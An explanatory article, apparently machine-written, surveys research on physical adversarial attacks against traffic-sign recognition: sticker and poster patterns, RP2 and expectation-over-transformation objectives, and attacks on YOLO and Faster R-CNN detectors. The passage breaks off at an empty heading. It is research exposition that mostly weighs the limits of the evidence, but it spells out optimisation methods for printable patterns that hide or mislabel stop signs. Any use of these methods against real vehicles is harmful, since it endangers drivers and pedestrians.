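# Physical attacks on machine vision: printed patterns, altered stop signs and the simpler option of removing the sign

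## How cameras read road signs and how they can be made to misread them

A physical attack on machine vision alters a real object so that a computer model working from camera images gets that object wrong. Researchers have carried out such attacks with printed stickers, posters and patterned objects. The altered stop sign became the best-known example because many cars now read road signs with a camera and the danger of missing a stop sign is obvious.

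Traffic sign recognition (TSR) is the car function that finds and reads road signs through a camera, usually one behind the windscreen. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence of such a camera for thirteen.

### From camera image to dashboard

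As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera produces a stream of images in which the sign fills a small but growing patch. A model called a detector searches the whole scene in each image, draws boxes around objects and gives each box a label and a score.

*You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced YOLO, the first of a family of detectors that attack researchers have used ever since. The original version shrinks the image to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a 7 by 7 grid. For each cell, the network outputs two boxes and one set of class probabilities, which makes 98 boxes per image. Each box has a confidence score that combines the chance that it contains any object with an estimate of how well it fits that object. The program multiplies this score by the class probability and keeps only the boxes whose product passes a threshold.

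In a hypothetical example, the box confidence is 0.9 and the probability of "stop sign" is 0.8. The score is their product, 0.72, so with a threshold of 0.5 the sign stays in the output. If an attacker lowers the class probability to 0.5, the score falls to 0.45 and the sign disappears from the output, even though the model has not mislabeled it.

YOLO locates and labels objects in one pass, so engineers call it a one-stage detector. Faster R-CNN, the other design common in this literature, has two stages. It first proposes boxes that might contain an object of any kind, then labels each box.

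A classifier assigns one label to an image that a person or another program has already cropped to the object, so an attacker only has to make it mislabel that crop. A detector computes its own box in every frame, so a pattern on the sign has to work for each box it computes. Some cars' software contains both kinds of model. Rodriguez Hervas's *Classifying Traffic Signs and Traffic Lights with SignNet and LightNet DNNs* describes a system at the chipmaker NVIDIA in which one network finds the signs and a second identifies their type, out of about 300 American and 200 European ones. In a design like that, an attack that changes only the label could still do harm even when the first network finds the sign correctly.

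The driver does not see these per-frame results. In the cars that Wang and colleagues tested, a new speed limit appeared on the display only when the car was halfway past the sign, the point from which the limit applies. One car kept a detected stop sign on display until it had passed it. An attack's success can therefore be measured in two ways, and the results can differ widely. The frame-level success rate is the share of camera frames in which the attack works. System-level success means that the attack changes what the car shows or does. An attack can work in most frames and still leave a correct stop sign on the dashboard if the car detected the sign once and kept it in memory.

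Some cars also brake in response to the signs they detect. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page of the owner's manual, describes a beta feature that uses the forward-facing cameras with GPS and map data. When it detects a stop sign, the touchscreen shows a message and a red line where the car will stop, and the car slows to a halt there. The driver then presses the accelerator to continue. The feature can make mistakes even without an attack. Tesla warns that even its latest maps lack some stop signs, so the car may ignore an intersection hidden from the cameras, and that the car may also slow down for a sign it has wrongly detected.

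### Who is driving

The consequences of a missed sign depend on whether a human is supervising. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the American road safety regulator, runs from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, the human drives and monitors the road, however much the car helps with steering and speed. At level 3, the system drives but the human must take over on request. Levels 4 and 5 don't need anyone at the wheel, though level 4 works only within limited service areas. A traffic sign recognition (TSR) function that only displays signs on the dashboard is at the bottom of this scale. Most of the cars in this report have driver assistance, where a person who can see the road is supposed to catch the error.

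A driverless car has no such person, but it may have other sources of information. Waymo (2020), which operates driverless cars, describes stored maps that already include the stop signs along a route and that a sticker on a sign would not change. Waymo (2021) adds that when the cameras detect a stop sign, lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, can help establish whether it is only a reflection. Both are the company's accounts of its own design, and neither is a test under attack.

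### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input deliberately designed to make a machine-learning model err. This wording comes from OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), by Ian Goodfellow and others. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term, said in a lecture that the field had no standard definition and that he preferred this one.

Many papers reserve the term "adversarial example" for a tiny change to an image that the model had labelled correctly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopted a broader definition because it focuses on the attacker. It requires only that an attacker supplied the input. It therefore covers an engineered pattern, meaning a sticker, poster or texture computed by optimisation against a model and then physically made. It also covers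 a plain alteration, such as a strip of tape that turns one digit into another, provided that whoever stuck it there meant to mislead the model.

Removing the sign does not fit the definition of an adversarial example well, because a model that detects no sign where there is none has made no mistake. Gilmer and colleagues wrote that if an attacker can reach the goal more easily without causing a labelling error, the study of adversarial examples may be missing something important about that system's security.

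### Flipping a label by arithmetic

How can a small change flip a label? Take a toy classifier for pictures of four pixels, with two possible labels. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel (0 for black, 1 for white) by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "stop sign" and a negative total means "speed limit". The weights are +2, −1, +3 and −2, and the picture has the brightness values 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7:

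2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.7 = +0.5, so the label is "stop sign".

The gradient of the score is the list of numbers that gives, for each pixel, how fast the score rises as that pixel gets brighter. In this simple model the gradient is just the list of weights. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most 0.1 therefore darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens the others:

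2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.3, so the label is "speed limit".

The direction of a change matters as much as its size. Brightening all four pixels by the same 0.1 would have raised the score to 0.7 and left the label unchanged.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this arithmetic to explain why the changes can be so small in real pictures. The attacker can shift the score by ε × m × n, where ε is the largest change allowed per pixel, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. In the toy case that is 0.1 × 2 × 4 = 0.8. With 10,000 pixels and weights of the same average size, a change of 0.00004 per pixel would produce the same shift. Random noise of the same size per pixel shifts the score far less, because its effects mostly cancel out.

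Neural networks are not linear in this way, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their "fast gradient sign method" computes the perturbation η as

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the cost, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker finds out for every pixel whether brightening or darkening it raises the cost, and moves all of them by ε in the harmful direction. One pass of calculation is enough. In their best-known demonstration a network that labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence labelled the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3%, at an ε of 0.007, and people could not see the difference. A simple linear model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s went from 1.6% errors to 99%, at a much larger ε of 0.25.

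Other researchers had attributed these errors to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps together with overfitting. The main evidence for the linear explanation is that a method that requires so little computation works so often.

### What the attacker knows and wants

The formula requires the model's gradient, and therefore its parameters. An attack computed with full access to the target is called a white-box attack. Someone without that access can try a transfer attack, which means computing the pattern on their own model, the surrogate, and using it on the target. Often both models make the same mistake. OpenAI also describes how an attacker can train a surrogate by feeding chosen inputs to the target and copying its answers. Wang and colleagues point out that the transfer attack is the realistic case for cars on sale, because manufacturers keep their sign-reading software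 closed and nobody has found a general way to reverse-engineer it.

Attackers also differ in the error they want to cause. An untargeted attack succeeds if the system gives the stop sign any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the system gives it the label the attacker chose, such as "speed limit 45". Against a detector, an attacker can also try to make a real sign go undetected (a hiding attack) or make the system report a sign that is not there (an appearing attack). Definitions of success vary slightly. *AdROD* (2026), which proposes a more robust detector, also counts an attack as successful if the detector draws its box in badly the wrong place.

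For appearing attacks, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) further requires that people do not read the object as the sign in question. Without this condition, planting an ordinary stop sign as a prank would count as an appearing attack. An attack that fools both drivers and cameras may be dangerous, but it does not reveal a weakness specific to machine vision.

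### From image files to printed paper

The early attacks were entirely digital. A timeline by Goodfellow (2016) starts with attacks on spam filters in 2004 and reaches neural networks in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues fooled image classifiers with changes that people could not see. In all the work on neural networks, the attacker gave the altered file directly to the model. An attacker can't do this with a car's camera. Any change has to pass through ink, air, a lens and a sensor, and a pattern of tiny pixel changes seems unlikely to survive.

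In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether altered pictures still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. They printed clean and altered pictures on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a handheld phone and used QR codes in the corners of the page to crop out each picture automatically. They then ran the crops through Inception v3, a standard image classifier to which they had full access. They compared three ways of computing the change: the single-step "fast" method, a "basic iterative" method that takes many small steps, and a "least likely class" method that steps towards the label the model rates least probable. The table gives the share of pictures that the classifier labelled correctly when each pixel could change by at most 16 out of 255 brightness levels, with 102 randomly chosen images per method.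 The destruction rate is the share of successful attacks that stopped working after the pictures were printed and photographed.

| Method | Clean photos | Altered files | Altered photos | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least likely class | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The crude, fast attack worked almost as well after the images were printed and photographed. The subtlest attack was highly effective on the digital files but lost most of its effect on paper, presumably because it depended on fine pixel values that printing and photography wipe out. An attacker who can choose the image does better still. When the researchers used only images on which the fast attack had already succeeded with high confidence, accuracy on the photographs fell to 5.1%. They also showed some printouts to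 an image-recognition app running a different model, and it mislabelled them too. This demonstrated that the attack can transfer between models, but the researchers did not measure how often it does.

The experiment is weak evidence about what would happen on roads. The camera pointed almost straight at a flat sheet in ordinary indoor light, QR codes marked where the picture was, and the attacker controlled every pixel of it. The classifier also got about a fifth or more of the clean photographs wrong. But Kurakin and colleagues didn't try to make their patterns survive being photographed, so a determined attacker could probably do better than these figures suggest.

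In 2016, Sharif and colleagues fooled face recognition with printed patterns on spectacle frames. They changed only the pixels on the frames, but changed them a great deal. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) records that by the end of 2017 researchers had also made solid objects that a classifier mislabelled from several angles, and stop signs that it misread in images cropped from video.

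Fooling a classifier with a cropped image of a sign is very different from fooling a detector in a moving car, especially one the attacker has never had access to, so a pattern that works in the laboratory may not work on the road. Someone who wanted a car to miss a stop sign also might not bother to compute a pattern, since they could simply knock the sign over.

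## How a printed pattern is made to survive distance, angle and ink

Unlike Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, later researchers included the distortions caused by the printer, the camera and the changing view in the calculation, so that the program searches for a pattern that still works despite them. The best-known method of this kind is Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), which produced the stop sign with black and white stickers. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) designed it around four obstacles that an attacker faces on a street but not when altering an image file.

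### The four obstacles

A camera in a moving car photographs the sign from a different distance and angle in every frame, in varying light and weather and sometimes through dirt, so a pattern that works from straight ahead may fail from the next lane.

The attacker also cannot control the background, which changes as the car moves. Methods designed for image files alter pixels anywhere in the picture, including the trees and sky around the object, but a sticker can alter only the sign.

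A camera may also fail to pick up a change as faint as the one that made a classifier label the panda as a gibbon. A physical pattern therefore has to be strong enough to be visible, and the attacker must then keep people from becoming suspicious.

Finally, printers make errors. They can produce only some of the colours a screen can show, and they get even those slightly wrong.

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the same paper, reports experiments on two classifiers that took images of only 32 by 32 pixels. If the crop fits tightly around a stop sign 76 cm high, each pixel covers about 2.4 cm of the sign, and any finer detail blurs into its surroundings.

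### Building the objective

RP2 uses optimisation to compute δ, a set of colour changes to the sign's pixels. It starts with some δ, calculates a number called the objective, which is lower for better patterns, and uses the gradient to adjust δ until the objective stops falling. All the attacker's requirements go into the objective.

Its core is the loss for one photograph x of the sign:

J(f(x + δ), y*)

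Here f is the classifier and y* is the label the attacker wants, for example "Speed Limit 45", so RP2 is a targeted attack. J measures how far the classifier's output for the altered picture is from y*.

The loss alone does not limit the size of the change, so RP2 adds a penalty, λ‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ measures the overall size of the change and λ is a weight that the attacker sets. A high λ keeps the pattern faint, but the pattern may then fail to fool the classifier.

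A pattern computed from one photograph may work only for that photograph, so RP2 averages the loss over many views. Suppose the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the target label, a common choice. If pattern A gets a probability of 0.9 from straight ahead but 0.05 from the side, its losses are 0.11 and 3.00, which average 1.55. If pattern B gets 0.6 from both positions, its average loss is 0.51. The program keeps B, which gets a lower probability from the front but produces the target label from both positions.

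Some of these views are the researchers' photographs of real signs at various distances and angles and in different light. A program made others by cropping the photographs at random, changing their brightness and distorting their geometry. In each view, an alignment function Tᵢ transforms the pattern to match the sign. If the sign appears rotated, for example, the function rotates the pattern by the same amount.

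The mask M confines the pattern δ to the sign. It is a grid with one entry per pixel of the classifier's input. The entry is 1 where the attacker may change the colour and 0 everywhere else, so multiplying δ by M removes every change outside the permitted area.

Eykholt and colleagues found that the mask's position affected how well the attack worked, so they searched for the sign's weak spots in two steps. They first allowed changes anywhere on the sign and penalized their size using the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. They then placed a smaller mask over the areas where the changes had concentrated and repeated the calculation with the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

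The L1 and L2 norms lead to different patterns. A change of 1 in a single pixel and a change of 0.25 in each of four pixels both have an L1 norm of 1, so an L1 penalty doesn't stop the program from putting the whole change on the most sensitive pixel. The L2 norm is 1 for the single pixel but only 0.5 for the four, so an L2 penalty favours spreading the change out. L1 is therefore useful for finding the vulnerable areas, and L2 is better suited to filling them.

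### Why the stickers look like graffiti

People would see any pattern strong enough for a camera to detect, so the researchers also used the mask to make the pattern look like ordinary vandalism. One set of stickers imitated "LOVE" and "HATE" graffiti, and another looked like abstract art. The researchers argued that people are used to defaced signs, so the pattern would "hide in the human psyche" and passers-by would have no reason to suspect an attack on a computer.

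This is plausible, and the paper includes a photograph of a real stop sign with graffiti. But the researchers did not test it on people or check how soon a road authority would clean or replace such a sign. A sticker attack works only while the sticker stays up.

### The printability score

The last term of the objective discourages colours that the printer cannot produce. Eykholt and colleagues took it from the earlier work on printed spectacle frames. The attacker first draws up a list of printable colours. For each colour in the pattern, the program multiplies together its distances from all the colours on the list, and then it adds up these products for the whole pattern:

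NPS = Σ over pattern colours p̂ of ( Π over printable colours p of |p̂ − p| )

A colour's non-printability score (NPS) is the product of its distances from each colour the printer can produce, so lower is better. If a printer could produce only two shades of grey, 0.1 and 0.9, a pattern colour of 0.5 would be 0.4 away from each and score 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A colour of 0.3 would score 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. A colour of 0.1 would score 0 × 0.8 = 0, because the printer can produce it exactly.

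The formula multiplies the distances because a colour needs to match only one entry on the list, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. If the formula added them, the printable 0.1 and the unprintable 0.5 would both score 0.8.

With all its terms, the objective is

λ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y*)

and the program looks for the δ that makes this total as small as possible. The attacker prints the result, cuts it out along the edges of the mask and sticks it on the sign. Evtimov and colleagues point out that this takes no special equipment beyond a colour printer and a camera. The calculation itself, however, requires the parameters of the classifier f, which are much harder to get hold of than a printer.

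### Simulating the views instead of photographing them

In the same year, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, reached a similar goal without photographing the object first. In their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), the attacker chooses a range of random distortions that stand in for the physical world. At each step of the optimisation, the program draws a fresh sample of distortions, applies them to the altered picture and improves the average result. It looks for the picture x′ that maximises

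average over t of [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

where x is the original picture, t is one distortion and P is the probability that the classifier gives the target label y*. The second part penalises the visible difference between the altered and original pictures after both have gone through the same distortion. Athalye and colleagues measured this difference in the LAB colour space, in which distances roughly match how different two colours look to people.

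For flat pictures, they used rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, scaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, shifts in position, slight changes in brightness, and noise. They took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and assigned each a random target label. They then tested each altered picture under 1,000 new random distortions. Inception v3, the classifier that Kurakin and colleagues had also attacked, gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average and a correct label 0.9% of the time. It was correct 70.0% of the time on the unaltered pictures.

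This test was run entirely on a computer, using distortions from the same ranges as those in the optimisation. The 96.4% therefore shows that the optimisation works, but does not estimate the success rate with real cameras. To test that, Athalye and colleagues printed solid objects, including a turtle that the classifier mostly labelled as a rifle. Simulation suits solid objects because a program can render them from any side.

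RP2 accounts for ink by steering the pattern towards printable colours. Athalye and colleagues found that the colours of their 3D prints varied from one print to the next, so they added colour error to the random distortions. Their program multiplied each colour channel by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3 and shifted it by up to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. A pattern that still works after these changes should also tolerate unpredictable colour errors in printing.

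A pattern that must survive a wider range of distortions generally has to change the object more. A pattern that only has to survive rotation, for example, can be fainter than one that must also survive shifting and rescaling. EOT also gives no guarantee for conditions outside the chosen range. If an attacker leaves out steep angles, the pattern may fail at them.

Athalye and colleagues objected that RP2 requires an attacker to take and prepare many photographs for every object, and that it has no clear extension to three dimensions. They were criticising the early version of RP2, which averaged over a fixed set of photographs. Eykholt and colleagues replied that simulation can miss subtle physical effects, and their later version combined photographs with simulated variations. Neither paper tested both methods on the same object, so these experiments don't settle how much the photographs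 add.

### The stop sign experiments

Eykholt and colleagues trained both target classifiers themselves. The first, LISA-CNN, was a small network that distinguished the 17 most common sign types in LISA, an American collection. It labelled 91% of the test images correctly. The second, GTSRB-CNN, was a larger network trained on a German collection in which the researchers had replaced the German stop signs with American ones. Its accuracy was 95.7%.

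One kind of altered stop sign was a full-size printed poster with faint changes all over its surface, meant to lie over the real sign and look like a faded version of it. The other was a real sign with stickers covering only parts of it.

The stationary test consisted of 15 photographs of each altered sign, taken from 5 to 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres) and from up to 60 degrees to the side. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier gave the target label and had correctly labelled a clean sign photographed from the same position. For the drive-by test, the researchers mounted a smartphone on a car and started filming about 250 feet (76 metres) from the sign. They drove towards it on a straight track at up to 20 mph (32 km/h) and used every tenth frame. Evtimov and colleagues give the raw counts:

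| Classifier | Alteration | Target label | Stationary photographs | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Faint poster | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |
| LISA-CNN | Graffiti stickers | Speed Limit 45 | 10 of 15 (66.7%) | Not reported |
| LISA-CNN | Abstract-art stickers | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 28 of 33 (84.8%) |
| GTSRB-CNN | Abstract-art stickers | Speed Limit 80 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |

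LISA-CNN labelled every clean stop sign correctly, so the alterations caused these errors. The percentages are less exact than they look. The 84.8% comes from 33 frames, so one more or one fewer successful frame would change it by three points. Those frames also aren't independent trials, because frames from the same short drive resemble each other.

With the abstract-art stickers, LISA-CNN's confidence in "Speed Limit 45" ranged from 0.37 to 0.79. GTSRB-CNN was the better classifier on ordinary images, but its confidence in its false label was as high as 0.99.

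The graffiti stickers failed five times, all within 10 feet of the sign, and in four of those cases the classifier correctly answered "Stop". eCampusOntario's *Adversarial Example in Physical World*, a chapter of an open textbook, describes the same effect in a drive-by video, where the classifier reads "Speed Limit 45" until the car is too close to stop reliably. Evtimov and colleagues put the minimum stopping distance at about 45 feet for a car travelling at 30 mph. Every stationary photograph was taken from closer than that, so the drive-by frames are more relevant evidence at such speeds.

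Eykholt and colleagues assumed that a driverless car would classify only some of its frames and take a majority vote. Under that rule, 28 wrong frames out of 33 would be more than enough to make the car misread the sign. They did not test this assumption on a car.

RP2 also worked on objects other than stop signs. A faint change to the arrow on a right-turn warning sign caused LISA-CNN to label it "Stop" in 11 of 15 photographs and give it other wrong labels in the remaining four, though the classifier's confidence never exceeded 0.52. Stickers computed to fool Inception v3 caused it to label a microwave as a phone in 9 of 10 photographs and a coffee mug as a cash machine in 10 of 14.

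### What the researchers did not test

The researchers photographed the signs and fed the pictures into their own classifier, according to *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Modules* (2017), an account by the Tech Policy Lab, a research group to which two of them belonged. They used no production cars and did not study the rest of a driverless car's control system. Wang and colleagues did not try the method on commercially available cars until years later.

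The attacks were also white-box attacks, which rely on access to the model. Eykholt and colleagues chose this approach because an attacker might reconstruct a car's model by reverse engineering, and because a defence should hold up against the strongest possible attacker. The first reason is doubtful for the closed software of cars on sale today. The second justifies the experiment as research into defences, but it does not make the attack likely. The researchers left open whether RP2 works without access to the model.

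The researchers cropped every picture to the sign by hand to match the pictures they had used to compute the pattern. They repeated the test of the abstract-art stickers with random crops that contained at least most of the sign. LISA-CNN gave the target label in 70% of cases and some wrong label in 90%, while GTSRB-CNN gave the target label in 60% and some wrong label in 100%. Random cropping therefore weakened the attacker's control over the label more than it helped the classifier recognise the stop sign. Critics objected that any cropping made the attack too easy, and the researchers went on to attack a full detector, YOLO v2, in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018).

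The road conditions were also mild. The track had no curves, the car never went faster than 20 mph, and the researchers made sure nothing blocked the sign. Light varied between indoor and outdoor pictures, but they did not control it, so their results don't show how much a low sun or darkness would matter.

### Less conspicuous patterns

Much of the later work on traffic signs kept the basic method and changed where the pattern goes or what it looks like. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists attacks that imitate rust, snow or shadows, and others that shine a projector or laser at the sign. Light leaves no trace, but it requires equipment and suitable lighting. Some researchers use image-generating networks to make patches that look more like real graffiti. Others use ordinary stickers and optimise only their position and angle, which avoids printing unusual colours.

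Ji and colleagues argue that most stickers are easy to notice because they cover the digits, arrows or words that drivers look at, and have to stay in place until the intended car comes along. Their attack, published in December 2025, puts the pattern in a narrow ring around the sign's border and leaves the middle untouched. The ring is 4% as wide as the picture's shorter side and covers, on average, less than a tenth of the pixels.

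A segmentation program traces the outline of the sign. A neural network then generates the pattern inside the ring, starting from the colours and texture of the original border. The attack is untargeted, so the network is trained to lower the classifier's score for the correct label. As in EOT, this score is averaged over four kinds of random distortion: rotations of up to 15 degrees and modest changes in size, brightness and contrast.

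Other terms keep the ring's colours close to those around it and match its texture to the background. The texture terms take effect only once the colours are close enough, because people hardly notice differences in texture between two areas of very different colour. Ji and colleagues also avoid extreme brightness values, which printers reproduce badly. This restriction serves a similar purpose to RP2's printability score.

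In one study, researchers trained four classifiers on images of 58 types of sign, with accuracies between 96.8% and 99.4%. In digital tests on 265 images, with full access to the model under attack, the best success rates for each classifier ranged from 80.1% to 92.0%. For the physical test, the researchers printed altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them in daylight with a phone and cropped the photographs. They took the photographs from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and from 15 degrees to either side. The patterns were computed against a version of GTSRB-CNN and fooled it in 78.3% of cases. The same patterns fooled the other three classifiers in 43.3%, 46.7% and 51.7% of cases. All four classifiers had read the clean printouts correctly.

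The transfer figures are probably higher than a typical pattern would achieve, because Ji and colleagues printed the examples that had transferred best in their digital tests.

The test distances were short, even allowing for the small printouts. If a sign fills the width of an A4 page, photographing it from 1.5 metres is roughly like photographing a full-size stop sign from 5.4 metres, while RP2's stationary test went out to 12 metres. Even within the shorter range, the edge patches succeeded less often as distance increased, which Ji and colleagues attribute partly to the size of the paper.

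The evidence that people would overlook the ring is even weaker. Ji and colleagues compared altered and original pictures with standard measures of image similarity. On one of these, where 1 means identical, their attack scored 0.929. A plain square patch scored higher, at 0.959, although they consider such patches conspicuous, so the measure evidently doesn't capture what a driver would notice. Their colour limit is also generous. It allows an average difference of 12 without penalty, on a scale where they describe anything from 10 to 49 as clearly noticeable. They did not show the signs to any human observers, but plan to.

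## From labelling a cropped sign to finding it in a street scene

Every altered stop sign described so far fooled a classifier that received pictures already cropped to the sign. A car's software has to find the sign first, using a program called a detector. In 2017, four researchers at the University of Illinois argued that nobody had yet made a printed pattern that could fool a detector. Over the next two years, other groups and three of those four researchers made patterns that fooled at least the detectors they were designed for.

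### Patterns that faded with distance

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tried to hide printed stop signs from YOLO. They cropped the signs out of 100 photographs, computed three altered versions of each and printed everything on A4 paper. They then photographed the sheets from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, distances they likened to viewing a real sign from a few metres away.

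From 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the clean prints but only 29% of those altered by the most effective method. From 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the clean prints and 27% of the altered ones, so the pattern made almost no difference. YOLO missed most of the clean prints at that distance, which left few detections for a pattern to prevent.

Distance weakened some patterns, but one set, which was coarser and computed against a sign classifier, worked better from further away. YOLO detected 47% of these prints from 0.5 metres and 7% from 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% of the clean ones. Lu and colleagues concluded that a pattern works best at a particular distance and loses its effect at others.

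They also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a webcam on the windscreen. YOLO mislabelled an altered sign in only one case, as a sports ball for two frames. They argued that a driverless car taking a majority vote over its frames would still recognise the sign. They left open whether anyone could make a pattern that works from most distances and angles. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

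The attack was weaker than it had to be. Lu and colleagues computed each pattern from a single picture, whereas RP2 and expectation over transformation, both new that year, average over many views. Their loss was also inefficient because it pushed all of YOLO's outputs towards zero, including the box coordinates, although an attacker only needs to lower the score for "stop sign". They acknowledged this inefficiency.

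### Running detectors on the sticker videos

The RP2 signs were a better test, because Evtimov and colleagues had designed them to work from many positions. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two off-the-shelf detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the published images and videos of those signs. Both detectors were trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled kinds of object, including stop signs.

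YOLO and Faster R-CNN both found the stop sign in every published photograph tested. In the videos, they detected the faded-looking posters and the stickered signs about as well as ordinary stop signs. Evtimov and colleagues then supplied full-resolution videos on request, and both detectors found the altered signs in those too. YOLO was worse than Faster R-CNN at detecting small, distant signs.

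Lu and colleagues published sample frames and videos but no frame counts, because they thought the effect was too strong to need a significance test. Their evidence is enough to show that the stickers did not hide the sign from the detectors, but not whether the stickers made the detectors miss it in a few frames.

It was also a transfer test, because the stickers had been designed to fool two small classifiers. Their failure against YOLO doesn't show that a pattern computed against YOLO would fail too. Lu and colleagues claimed only that there was no evidence yet that anyone could make a physical object that fools a detector.

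### Why a cropped picture is an easier target

They also thought success against a cropped classifier was poor evidence about detectors, because tight cropping removes much of the variation that a pattern has to survive. A sign 60 pixels wide and a sign 200 pixels wide both end up 32 pixels wide after cropping and resizing. A sign seen from 60 degrees to the side looks half as wide as it is tall, but resizing the crop to a square stretches it back. An attack that seems to tolerate changes in distance and angle may therefore have been tested against little variation in either.

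The classifiers' input images were also very small. Almost every pixel in a tight crop belongs to the sign, so at 32 by 32 pixels an attacker may need to change relatively few of them. A single grid cell in the original YOLO detector covers 64 by 64 pixels, four times as many as the whole crop. This objection is weaker for distant signs, which cover few pixels in a detector's input too.

A detector's boxes are also inaccurate. A box may be too large or slightly off to one side, which shifts the stickers relative to its edges. Lu and colleagues suspected that such shifts would disrupt the pattern. Eykholt and colleagues' later random-crop test suggests otherwise, since both of their classifiers still got at least 90% of the loosely cropped pictures wrong.

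Finally, a detector uses the sign's surroundings, which cropping removes. YOLO computes each box from features of much of the picture, so a pole or a road may raise the "stop sign" score even when the pattern has disrupted the sign's own features.

Lu and colleagues also made a more theoretical argument. A classifier that is accurate on test pictures can be wrong about only a small share of realistic pictures. For one pattern to work from many distances and angles, every view of the altered sign would have to be among these rare errors. They saw no good reason for a network's errors to be organised this way, and thought it more likely that cropping had made the views nearly identical. They conceded that training on many views of each object could produce such a structure. Later attacks suggest that it exists, or at least that an optimisation program can find enough of it to be useful.

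### Lowering the score of every box

To hide a sign from a classifier, an attacker has to lower one probability. YOLO v2, the version that Eykholt and colleagues attacked next, divides the picture into 19 by 19 cells and computes five boxes for each, which makes 1,805. The sign stays in the output if even one of them passes the threshold. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, they therefore replaced the loss in RP2 with the highest stop-sign probability anywhere in the scene:

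J_d = max over cells s and boxes b of P(s, b, "stop sign")

Suppose three boxes around the sign have probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.25. The program first lowers the 0.8. Once that falls below 0.6, the second box determines the loss, and the program continues until all three are below 0.25.

A lower average probability doesn't always mean the sign is better hidden. Probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.40 average 0.17, but the detector still reports a stop sign because of the third box, while three probabilities of 0.20 hide the sign despite their higher average. This may not matter much in practice. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry tried lowering the average and lowering the highest probability, and found that lowering the average worked slightly better.

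The first patterns Eykholt and colleagues computed failed as soon as the sign moved to another part of the picture, probably because the detector also used the surroundings. They therefore had the program place the sign at a random position and angle in each round, and also simulated changes in size and perspective.

They also made the pattern smoother, since coarse pixelation reduced its range. They replaced the penalty on the size of the changes with one on total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. In a row of four pixels, the changes 0, 1, 0, 1 have a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. Both have the same L1 and L2 norms, so the old penalty did not distinguish between them. The new one favours larger patches of even colour, which a camera can detect from further away.

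In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) attacked Faster R-CNN, a detector that discards overlapping boxes between its two stages. That step has no usable gradient, so in each round their program ran the first stage, treated the surviving boxes as fixed and adjusted the pattern to reduce the average labelling loss over all of them. Like Athalye and colleagues, they averaged over random distortions, and they also varied the background. They let the program change only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white letters.

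Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, attacked both YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN. For hiding attacks, their program minimised

α · C + β · p + c / D

where C is the confidence that a box contains an object and p is the probability that the object is a stop sign. D measures how far the pattern changes the features that the detector computes for the sign in its inner layers. Because D is in the denominator, the program is rewarded for making this change large. The weights α, β and c were 1, 1 and 0.1.

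They also accounted for context with a program that collected street scenes using a search engine and placed the altered sign where a stop sign would plausibly stand. These scenes raised the attack's success rate from 31% to 53% on YOLO v3 and from 43% to 67% on Faster R-CNN when the camera faced the sign from 5 to 25 metres away. Adding the feature term raised the YOLO v3 rate further to 60%.

### Results on the detectors under attack

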